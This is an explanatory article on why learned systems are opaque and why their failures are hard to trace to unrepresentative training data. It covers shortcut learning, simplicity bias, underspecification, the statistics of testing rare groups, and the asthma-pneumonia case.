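# Opaque machine-learning systems and the difficulty of tracing failures to unrepresentative training data

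## What makes a learned system opaque and its training data unrepresentative

In machine learning, a program derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Hospitals use learned systems to read X-rays, banks use them to judge loan applications, and phone makers use them to turn speech into text. If the examples leave out or distort part of the world, training can produce a wrong rule, and the fault is often hard to trace.

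A learned system is opaque when people can see its inputs, outputs and even its internal numbers, but cannot tell from them what rule it follows. Its training data are unrepresentative when their make-up differs from the cases the system will meet, either in who or what they include or in which features occur together. The difference may have gone unnoticed when the data were new.

### How training produces a rule

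The most common kind of training uses pairs of examples and labels, such as a photograph of an animal and the animal's name. The program that learns from these pairs is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function made of many simple connected units. Each connection has a number called a weight, and the weights make up most of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

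Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set out the procedure. The weights start at values drawn at random. The training program computes a loss, which measures how far the network's output lies from the correct label, and then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w_i^{(n+1)} = w_i^{(n)} - \epsilon \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i}\left(w^{(n)}, x, y\right)$$

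Here $w_i$ is a single weight, $n$ counts the steps and $\epsilon$ sets the size of each step. The fraction is the slope of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to that weight, given all the current weights $w^{(n)}$, an example $x$ and its label $y$. After very many steps, the developers run a held-out test on examples set aside from the same collection as the training data. They usually accept the network if it does well, and otherwise they change the settings and train again.

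A simple example shows how a program can learn a wrong rule. Suppose a program must detect tuberculosis from two yes-or-no inputs, $a$, a sign of disease in the lung, and $b$, a mark that older X-ray machines leave on the image. Its output is $w_1a + w_2b$, and the target is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one. Suppose every sick patient in the training data was X-rayed on an old machine and every healthy one on a new machine. Then $a$ and $b$ always agree, so the slope of the loss is the same for both weights at every training step, and weights that start at zero rise equally until each reaches one half. The loss is now zero, and the program makes no mistakes on held-out data from the same collection. But a sick patient on a new machine and a healthy patient on an old one both score one half, so the program cannot tell them apart.

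The same problem occurs in real data. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that tuberculosis images often come from poorer countries, where older machines leave a digital signature that systems learn to associate with the disease. The article mentions this only in passing and gives no figures. The signature is a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no lasting connection to it. A learned rule that relies on such a cue is called a shortcut.

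In the toy case, adding some sick patients from new machines would break the tie, and training would push $w_1$ towards 1 and $w_2$ towards 0. In the article, the computer scientist Olga Russakovsky describes the same remedy for photographs in which sunglasses and hats usually appear together. Designers can add artificial images of faces with only one of the two, but they must first know about the pairing.

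### Errors in code and errors in weights

When ordinary software gives a wrong answer, a programmer can step through the instructions and correct the faulty line, such as one that compares a date with the wrong year. Nobody wrote the rules that a learned system follows, so its errors can't be traced to a faulty line or identified as departures from a written instruction.

The toy program is a transparent model, meaning that its form is simple enough for a person to read its whole rule directly. Anyone who does will see a weight of one half that should be zero. The error is easy to find because the program has only two weights and somebody had already given the machine's mark its own named input. A network that analyzes X-rays takes in pixels instead, and it may have millions of weights, none of which has to represent the mark.

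Stein and Raidl point out that the slope used to adjust one weight can depend on the current value of every other weight, and that each adjustment changes the slopes at the next step. A wrong rule therefore ends up spread over many weights, which may also help produce correct answers elsewhere.

*AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing AI risks that the US standards institute NIST published in January 2023, lists risks that are new or greater than in traditional software. They include "increased opacity" and data that may not be "a true or appropriate representation of the context or intended use", as well as datasets that go stale, systems with billions or even trillions of decision points, and the difficulty of knowing what to test. Testers of a learned system can't work from written instructions, as they can with ordinary software, so they have to guess which parts of the world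 the data left out.

The list was compiled from workshops and public comment, so it contains the concerns of practitioners and researchers but no measurements. A notice on NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the web version of one chapter, says that a revision is in progress. The framework lists opacity and unrepresentative data separately, though each makes the other worse. If people could read the rule a system had learned, they would often see signs of a bad dataset in it.

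### Three sources of opacity

In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a work on AI in medicine, restates them as intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch. Looking inside the model helps with only some of these.

Concealment means that a developer keeps the model, its data or both secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, finds that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary and that openness about training data is limited and inconsistent. It acknowledges that trade secrets sometimes justify this. Disclosure remedies concealment, but disclosing the model alone is only a partial remedy. Some companies let anyone download their models' weights, but the weights do not include the training data.

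*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing how a particular run went, including the hardware and input data. For a training program, the input data are the training examples. A company could therefore publish its algorithm and code in full without revealing a gap in the training data.

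Opacity caused by technical illiteracy depends on who is examining the system. A doctor who cannot read a model's code may work beside an engineer who can. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) stresses, following Burrell, that opacity can belong to users as well as to systems. Inspection by someone with the right training removes this kind of opacity.

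Cognitive mismatch is the opacity that remains even when an expert has access to everything. It comes partly from volume, since no one can check so many weights or training examples. *Practical Judgment* calls this opacity in practice, and adds that there will often be opacity in principle too, because the system forms its own patterns from the data. More staff might in theory get through the volume, but they would still lack names for what they found. In the Communications of the ACM article, Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist at MIT, says that neural networks find the features that maximise accuracy, and that "we don't understand what features they use."

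Stein and Raidl argue that a developer who has the learning algorithm, settings, code and training data has a complete description of how the network learned, but still may not understand it. They cite the philosopher Anders Søgaard's term "training-opacity", which means that experts cannot tell, on inspection, how the training data produced the parameters. This is the kind of opacity closest to the problem of tracing failures to unrepresentative data. They conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible, and that the search for ways to reduce it, other than building interpretable systems from the start, "might be a pipe dream".

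Their argument is conceptual, and it seems too strong when applied to data faults. A developer who doesn't understand how millions of weights changed during training can still find out that a particular gap in the data caused a particular kind of error. Besides reading the system, a developer with full access can change the data, retrain and compare the results.

### How data can misrepresent the world

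The simplest fault in training data is that a group is missing or rare. *Datasets*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes a well-documented example, a collection of recorded speech from the late 1980s called TIMIT. Of its 630 speakers, 70% were men, 578 were white and 26 were Black. Most worked for Texas Instruments, and the makers left a few speakers with foreign accents off the published disc. According to the textbook, it is unsurprising that early speech recognisers had marked racial and demographic biases. Commercial recognisers still perform unevenly along racial lines, but their makers train them on proprietary data, so outsiders cannot check whether a similar gap is the cause.

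A dataset can also include everyone and still tie a spurious cue to the label, as with the old X-ray machines. The cue can be an everyday object rather than something technical. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, took many of its pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and a system trained only on its crab pictures might learn to associate crabs with dinner plates. Similarly, a system trained on photographs of skin cancer can learn to treat a ruler beside a mole as a sign of cancer.

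Past decisions can change the outcomes that a dataset records. In one set of hospital records, pneumonia patients who also had asthma died less often than others because doctors had treated them more intensively. A system trained on such records may rate asthma as protective. Although the records are accurate, they reflect the effects of treatment, and the system has to predict patients' risk before they are treated.

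Labels can lump unlike cases together. Suppose a hospital marks every scan with a tumour "abnormal", whether the tumour is large and plain or small and faint. A system could score well on abnormal scans overall while missing most of the faint tumours. The scans with faint tumours would form a hidden subgroup, a set of cases that no label marks out and on which the system does much worse than average. Annotators also introduce their own biases. For example, they may call a woman in a lab coat a nurse more often than a doctor or a chemist.

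Finally, data can become unrepresentative as the world changes after it is collected. The Adult dataset, which researchers still use widely to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, comes from the 1994 US census database. Partly because of the data's age, almost all the Black people and almost all the women in it fall below that line. A model fitted to those records applies the wage patterns of 1994 to people today.

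NIST warns that bias is broader than demographic balance and the representativeness of data, and the list above supports this. Counting the people in each group would reveal the gap in TIMIT, but it would not reveal the problem with the tuberculosis images if the collection had the right number of patients from every country.

### Noticing, describing and explaining a failure

People often say they have "found the bias" in a system when they have done one of three different things: noticed that it fails, described which cases it fails on, or shown that the data caused the failure.

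A held-out test shares the gaps of the collection it came from, so it can miss a failure that an external test, on examples gathered elsewhere, would catch. An external test can easily become a held-out one, as happened with NIST's collection of handwritten digits. The original training digits came from two thousand Census Bureau employees and the test digits from five hundred high-school students. MNIST, the popular version of the collection, mixed the two groups' digits and split them again. After that, a good score no longer showed whether a system trained on the employees' writing could read the students'.

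To describe a failure, investigators have to find what the failing cases have in common, and averages for known groups can mislead them. Barocas and colleagues report that a standard model trained on the Adult data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 is right about 85% of the time overall, 91% for Black people and nearly 93% for women. The higher figures don't show that the model serves those groups better, because almost everyone in them earns less than $50,000. A model that always answered "less" would also score high, but it would be wrong about every high earner in those groups. A group's average can therefore hide errors concentrated in a smaller set of people within it.

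To establish that the data caused an error, an investigator has to rule out many other causes, including label mistakes, a bug in the code that prepares the images, and the choice of starting weights. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment by Glorot and Bengio in which the method of drawing the starting weights changed the test error by up to 12%. If several different models trained on the same data make the same mistake, that suggests the data is the cause, because any good system will find the same regularities in it. This is not proof, since the cases may just be hard.

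Inspecting the training data does not settle what caused a failure either. Stein and Raidl also describe work by Koh and Liang, who altered a single training image too slightly for the eye to notice. After retraining, the model changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images. Koh and Liang designed the change to do harm, so it is weak evidence about ordinary datasets, but it shows that a person inspecting the data may be unable to see the cause of an error. The strongest evidence comes from correcting the suspected fault, retraining with everything else unchanged, and checking whether the error goes away.

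An account of a decision can be true but incomplete. NIST separates transparency, which answers "what happened" in a system, from explainability, which answers "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability, which answers "why". Suppose an investigator learns that a system classified a patient as sick because of a mark on the X-ray. The investigator still has to find out from the training data why the system came to rely on that mark.

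### The families of transparency method

Developers can avoid part of the problem by using a transparent model, if one is accurate enough for the task. Otherwise, they can use a post hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after training to account for an opaque model's behaviour. The most common form, feature attribution, scores each part of an input, such as each region of an X-ray, by its contribution to the output. Another form fits a simpler model to the opaque model's outputs. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) cautions that the two models work differently internally and that the simpler one can be a highly unreliable guide to the original.

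Some methods search a system's errors for groups of similar cases, and dataset audits examine the make-up of the data. Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output. According to NIST's framework, support for tracing decisions to subsets of the training data can help with both transparency and accountability. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to split a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. Researchers hope that people can name each feature.

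When the cause of a real failure is unknown, nobody can be sure that any of these methods has identified it correctly. Experimenters therefore often deliberately add a spurious cue to the training data or leave a gap in it, then check whether the method finds the fault.

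## Theory: why good test scores can hide a gap in the data

A learned system can score very well on a held-out test even when its training data have a serious gap. The reasons are mostly simple enough to work out on paper, and they also explain why a bigger test of the same kind often doesn't help.

### A cue that always agrees with the label

Suppose a developer wants a system that recognises cows. In the developer's photographs, every cow stands on grass, and the pictures without cows contain no grass. Training could then produce a rule that detects cows or one that detects grass. The table shows the results of both rules on four held-out pictures and two pictures from elsewhere.

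| Photograph | Source | Correct answer | Cow rule | Grass rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in a meadow | Same collection | cow | cow | cow |
| Cow on a green hillside | Same collection | cow | cow | cow |
| Boat at sea | Same collection | no cow | no cow | no cow |
| Car in a street | Same collection | no cow | no cow | no cow |
| Cow on a beach | Elsewhere | cow | cow | no cow |
| Empty meadow | Elsewhere | no cow | no cow | cow |

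Both rules get all four held-out pictures right. They would also score the same on four million held-out pictures, because they differ only on kinds of picture that the collection does not contain. An explanation of the system's answers might show which rule it follows, but feature attribution, one way of producing such explanations, has proven limits.

If cows and grass appear together almost always but not quite, the scores differ, but too little to help much. When one picture in a hundred breaks the pattern, the grass rule still scores 99%. A developer who sees 99% has little reason to ask what the other 1% of pictures have in common.

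Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues describe real shortcuts of this kind in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Their examples include cows on beaches and a network that labelled an empty green landscape as a herd of grazing sheep.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrated the effect by training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned to use position. At least three rules would have passed the held-out test: one based on shape, one based on position, and one that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Geirhos and colleagues point out that nothing in the training data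 indicated which rule the network's makers intended.

They also doubt that much larger datasets remove the problem. Many spurious cues come from real regularities (cows do usually stand on grass), so a developer who collects ten times as many pictures in the same way will mostly get more examples of the same regularity.

### Why training tends to settle on the simple cue

The rules tie in the table, so the table doesn't show which one training will produce. The tuberculosis program described earlier relied equally on the disease and the machine's mark. Neural networks often rely much more on one cue than the other, usually the easier one.

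Networks rely on shortcuts partly because a simple cue that gives the right answer on nearly all the training examples brings the loss and its slopes close to zero. The weights then barely move, and the network may never learn a harder feature. Geirhos and colleagues add that the network's architecture, the training data and the method of adjusting the weights all affect which rules are easy to learn. For instance, a convolutional network, which scans a picture with the same small filters everywhere, could not have learned the position shortcut in the star-and-moon experiment.

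In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured how strong this tendency can be. They defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate two classes. The simplest features need a single cut, while more complex features, where the classes alternate in bands, need several. For a network with one hidden layer, and data with one feature of each kind, they proved that ordinary training puts nearly all the weight on the single-cut feature, even though either feature alone would give perfect answers.

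They then tried larger networks on images. Each image stacked a handwritten digit from MNIST on top of a photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures. In one class a zero sat above a car, and in the other a one sat above a truck. Four standard networks, trained on 50,000 of these images, classified new ones perfectly. Shuffling the vehicles between images left the networks' answers unchanged, but shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The vehicles could also be used to tell the classes apart, since one of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the vehicles alone.

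In another experiment, Shah and colleagues used artificial data in which the simple feature could give the right answer 95% of the time and each complex feature could give it every time. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95% on held-out data. Without that feature, they learned the complex ones and scored 100%. A developer who saw only the 95% score could not have known that a perfect rule was available. Ensembles, which combine the answers of several networks, also ignored every complex feature.

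A network can favour a less reliable cue if that cue is easier to detect. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They built datasets that varied the two independently and compared trained networks with the best possible classifier. In one set-up, the intended feature indicated the right class 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, and this bias was greater in deeper networks.

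The same thing happened with pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square. An image-recognition network relied more on the shape that covered more of the picture, even when that shape predicted the label less reliably. Hermann and colleagues suggest that this may explain why networks so often use backgrounds instead of the smaller objects in front of them. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) gives a related explanation, that networks first learn whatever varies most across the raw data, which is often colour or background.

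Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, showed little of this bias in Hermann's experiments. That counts in favour of transparent models, but they can still fail. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied linear classifiers on tasks so easy that one would expect the classifiers to learn the intended rule. Ordinary training still led the classifiers to use spurious cues, because of imbalances that the cues create in the data.

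More data can sometimes displace a shortcut, and a recent theory predicts when. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule costs $L$ bits to write down, plus $D$ extra bits for each example because its predictions are imperfect. With $N$ examples the total is $L + N D$. A shortcut is cheap to write down but costs more per example, so the intended rule becomes the shorter option only when $N$ exceeds

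$$N^{*} = \frac{L_{\text{intended}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{intended}}}$$

If the intended rule takes 5,000 more bits to write down than the cue but saves 0.05 bits per example, the learner switches to it at 100,000 examples. If the cue always agrees with the label, as in the cow pictures, the intended rule saves nothing and the learner never switches.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits with small watermarks. The predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976. With still more data, networks made a second switch, this time for the worse, from the digits' shapes to the watermarks, which were harder to learn but more predictive in the training data. The watermarks differed from one source of images to another, so a rule based on them could fail on a new source. The theory assumes that competing rules use entirely separate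 features, whereas real networks blend features and shift between them gradually.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from artificial data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that earlier researchers used datasets such as the digit-and-vehicle images because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. The results also depend on the training method. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks trained on the digit-and-vehicle images can use the vehicles after all, if one selects their most important features in a different way. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares standard training with Muon, a newer method of adjusting weights with which a network learns several features at once. On digits with a spurious pixel, the standard method did better when the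 pixel was faint and Muon did better when it was bright. The preference for simple cues therefore looks like a strong tendency of standard training that can help as well as harm.

Theorists have also tried to use availability to detect shortcuts. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes one such measure and a weakness in it: when the data contain several shortcuts, it can miss those the network learns later.

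### Choices that the data leave open

In the cases so far, the data push training towards a particular wrong rule. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a different problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on the held-out test. Those models may differ in how well they work in new conditions, and the procedure returns one of them more or less arbitrarily.

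Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. In a standard model, infections depend on a transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early data determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.4 with 5 infectious days and a rate of 0.25 with 20 infectious days both give growth of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early data equally well. But if the epidemic runs its course, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 48% in the second. Which pair the computer chooses depends on where its search for the best values happened to start.

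Neural networks have far more adjustable numbers than this, and training starts from arbitrary values for them. A random seed, the number that determines a computer's random choices, sets those values and usually the order of the training examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They then ran the copies on stress tests, which are designed to check behaviour that the held-out test does not cover. Some used ImageNet pictures that had been pixelated, blurred or otherwise degraded. Another used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions.

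| Test | Average accuracy of the 50 networks | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| ImageNet, altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ImageNet, motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks' scores varied over twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on the held-out test, and a network's held-out score was almost no help in predicting its score on the degraded pictures. On ObjectNet, the scores varied only about twice as much as on matching ImageNet pictures. The largest differences between networks therefore come from artificially degraded pictures. The large drop in average accuracy is separate from this variation, since all 50 networks share it.

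The same work includes an experiment closer to practical use, in which the team trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting point of the final stage of training. They tested the networks on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. Accuracy varied more between networks on the new camera than on the standard test, and chance would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.007). Two of the networks gave almost equally trustworthy probabilities on the four familiar cameras, but on the new camera one network's probabilities were clearly more trustworthy than the other's. The test had only 287 images from the new camera, so it can't measure these differences precisely.

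Seeds can also determine how far a model relies on a particular shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained Google's language model BERT from scratch five times, and adapted each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All the models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test. The team also checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these gender associations and the real share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some models but only 0.3 in others.

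Transparent models can have the same problem. Some genetic risk scores are linear models that add up the effects of many variants in a person's DNA. Neighbouring variants tend to occur together, so a score can often use either of two variants with nearly the same results. Researchers built 1,000 such scores for pressure inside the eye, all about equally accurate for the mostly British population that supplied the training data. Their accuracy varied far more for people outside that population, and accuracy in one group was only weakly related to accuracy in the other (a rank correlation of 0.135). Anyone could read these models' weights, but they would not show which variants cause high pressure and which merely occur alongside those that do.

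Underspecification makes it harder to trace a failure to the data. If ten models trained identically except for the random seed perform differently on images from a new camera, the lack of such images in the training data is only part of the cause. The training data did not determine how the models would handle those images, so their performance also depended on the seed. Retraining on corrected data is also a less reliable test of a suspected fault, because a new seed alone might remove the error. The investigator needs to retrain several times with the correction and several times without it, and then compare the two sets of models.

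More recent work on language models suggests that seeds matter most where data are scarce. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that models trained with different seeds came to agree faster and more reliably in their predictions of frequent words than of rare ones. Only the larger models converged again late in training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides 45 new training runs for studying such effects, with nine seeds for each of five model sizes. The largest of these models has 410 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

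In many comparisons, models with higher held-out accuracy also do better on data from elsewhere. This seems to count against these worries, but *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) finds that the pattern can reverse. On coloured digits with few wrong labels, the two kinds of accuracy rose together. With many wrong labels, the models that did better on data like the training set did worse on data in which colour was a poorer guide to the label. The reversal occurred when training continued until the models fitted even the wrong labels, but not when training stopped early.

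Another idea is to train several models and see how often they agree on new cases, which requires no labels. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that agreement tracks accuracy almost perfectly when the data contain no spurious cue. When they do, agreement is higher than accuracy would justify, as one would expect if the models had learned the same shortcut and made the same mistakes. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but the data may still be flawed when the models agree.

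### The arithmetic of rare groups

A group can also be present in the test and still escape notice because it is small. Suppose that a group makes up 0.5% of cases, and that a system is wrong about 60% of them but only 4% of all other cases. The overall error rate is

$$0.005 \times 0.60 + 0.995 \times 0.04 = 0.0428$$

or 4.28%. If the system handled the group as well as everyone else, the rate would be 4%. A test of 1,000 random cases has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, so nobody could detect a difference of 0.28 points in it. The same small number limits what training can gain from the group. Correcting all the excess errors in it would improve the average by only 0.28 points, and a slightly better rule for the majority could improve it by more.

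Would testers at least come across one of the failures? The chance that a random case belongs to the group and the system gets it wrong is 0.005 × 0.60, or 0.003. The chance of at least one such failure in $n$ random cases is

$$1 - (1 - 0.003)^{n}$$

which reaches 95% at about 1,000 cases. That sounds manageable, but a test of that size also produces about 43 errors in all, and only about three of them come from the group. Someone would have to notice that those three cases have something in common that sets them apart from the other 40.

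Measuring the group's error rate takes many more cases. To estimate a rate $p$ to within a margin $m$, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

$$\frac{1.96^{2} \times p(1-p)}{m^{2}} = \frac{1.96^{2} \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{0.1^{2}} \approx 92$$

members of the group for a margin of 10 percentage points. Since only one case in 200 belongs to the group, this means about 18,400 random cases.

A tester who samples by group can pick 92 members of the group directly and get the same precision with one two-hundredth of the cases. The tester can still work out the overall error rate by weighting each group's result by its real share. But the tester has to know that the group matters and be able to recognise its members. Hospital records may include which camera took an image, but no record identifies hidden subgroups like those researchers have found in medical images.

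Even when the characteristics are known, they soon combine into too many groups to test. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, and testing 92 cases of each would require about 94,000 cases. Real tests are often much smaller. D'Amour and colleagues used a skin-condition test set of roughly 4,100 images, but only 109 showed skin type V, one of the darker types on the scale dermatologists use. They considered 109 images too few for a reliable result.

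If the source of the test cases contains no members of the group, the chance of observing a failure in that group is zero for every $n$. A hospital that treats only adults cannot learn how a system performs on children by testing it on more of its own patients.

*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that a model's bias toward simple rules can widen the performance gap between groups even when the data contain equal numbers from each group and no obvious shortcut. This can happen simply because one group's cases are more complex for the model than another's.

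### Miles needed to test a self-driving car

The same arithmetic applies to any rare failure. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, used it to ask how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. If $R$ is the chance of completing a mile without a failure, then the confidence $C$ that $n$ failure-free miles provide, and the number of miles needed for a given confidence, are

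$$C = 1 - R^{n}, \qquad n = \frac{\ln(1 - C)}{\ln R}$$

Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least that safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

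That is the most favourable case. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the cars would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years, to estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, they would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing it. More common failures are much easier to measure. For reported injuries, which occur 77 times per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough, which the fleet could drive in two months.

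The figures in years depend on the size of the fleet. A fleet of 2,500 cars on the same schedule would cover 275 million miles in about six months. But the formula treats every mile as equivalent. Miles in dry, sunny cities provide no evidence about driving in snow, just as tests on adults provide none about children. Retraining the software during the test also causes a problem, because the new version may do equally well on ordinary roads but behave differently in rare situations. Some of the faults behind robotaxi recalls were discovered only on public roads.

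Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot establish safety before release, and they recommend adding simulations and tests of particular scenarios. With these methods, a tester can stage a rare event a thousand times in a day, but somebody must first think of the event. Sampling by group has the same advantage and limitation.

### How often such faults occur

The theory describes what happens if a cue always agrees with the label, or if a group makes up 0.5% of cases and has a 60% error rate. Those figures are invented, so they don't show how common these faults are in practice. Real values would have to be measured in real systems, and the developer of a system with a hidden gap does not know them.

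The experiments don't show how often deployed systems have such faults either. D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in every application they studied, but they studied only a handful and designed their tests to expose it. Geirhos and colleagues collected striking failures from many fields without counting the systems that had none. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their results hold beyond their own datasets. To estimate the frequency, researchers would have to draw a fair sample of deployed systems and test each one on cases that its developers had no part in collecting.

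## Case reports: how specific data faults were found

Much of what researchers know about data faults in real systems comes from case reports, which describe one system in detail and explain how someone found the fault. Most of the reports below are medical, and these usually measure a model by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

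### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, a research project compared several ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is safer for them and cheaper. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple linear model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) recounts that the project's members nevertheless judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

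They did so because the project was also testing a different model, a program that produces if-then rules, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. As described earlier, hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have withdrawn the treatment that kept asthmatic patients alive.

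Caruana and colleagues write that the neural networks had "certainly" learned the rule too. That is a reasonable inference, since logistic regression had also learned it, but they report no test of the networks. The project's members knew several ways to repair the asthma rule, such as removing the asthma input or retraining without asthmatic patients. They were more worried about similar rules that nobody had thought of. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received especially intensive care. An investigator who suspects a rule can change the relevant input and see whether the network's prediction changes, but this doesn't help with rules that nobody suspects.

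The explanation for the asthma pattern comes from knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma. It is very plausible, but Caruana and colleagues did not demonstrate it by experiment or compare asthmatic patients who received intensive care with those who did not.

### How an additive model displays a rule

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a generalized additive model, or GAM. This kind of model computes a separate score from each input and adds the scores together:

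$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a starting value that is the same for everyone, and each $f$ is a function of one input, such as age, so a computer can draw it as a graph. Training determines the shape of each function, and the graphs together make up the whole model. Caruana and colleagues used an extended version with some functions of two inputs, which appear as coloured grids. Their pneumonia model had 46 inputs and 10 such pairs, so a doctor could read all of it in 56 pictures.

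The starting value is about −2.2, which corresponds to a death rate of about 10%. The age graph adds about 0.35 for a patient of 86, and the temperature graph adds at least 1 for a fever above 41.5°C. If all the other scores are zero, an 86-year-old with such a fever has a total of about −0.85, or a 30% chance of death. The asthma graph has only two positions, yes and no, and "yes" lowers the score. A doctor can see the mistake at once from the graph, and can delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk.

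The graphs also revealed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care. The heart-rate graph had an odd shape because the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120 beats per minute. Whoever prepared the records had entered zero for the 91% of patients whose heart rate was normal or not measured.

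A graph can show a pattern in the data without explaining its cause. The asthma graph would look the same if asthma really protected people. Caruana and colleagues also warn that the graphs can change if developers add or remove inputs and retrain, because correlated inputs can substitute for one another. Retraining without the asthma input might therefore leave part of the problem in place, since the model could partly rely on a correlated input such as wheezing instead.

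### Whether high-stakes decisions require transparent models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should not use opaque models for high-stakes decisions and then try to explain them. In Rudin's view, such explanations are likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm, and developers can instead design models that are interpretable from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) takes the same position. It argues that the field grew up around low-stakes tasks such as online advertising, where a few mistakes matter little, and that most developers never try to build an interpretable model. It also questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque model.

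The pneumonia data give this argument some support. The extended additive model had an AUC of 0.857, higher than logistic regression (0.843) and two opaque methods that combine many decision trees (0.846 and 0.849). A 2017 talk abstract, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports that the model is as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s. Had the readable model existed at the time, hospitals could have chosen it without losing accuracy.

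Defenders of opaque models can reply that an additive model will not always perform as well. The 1990s project found its largest gap, 0.86 against 0.77, on a dataset that Caruana and colleagues did not analyse in 2015, so their results don't show that an additive model would have closed it. If it wouldn't have, rejecting the neural network would have meant sending more dangerously ill people home, and someone would have to weigh that harm against the risk of hidden rules.

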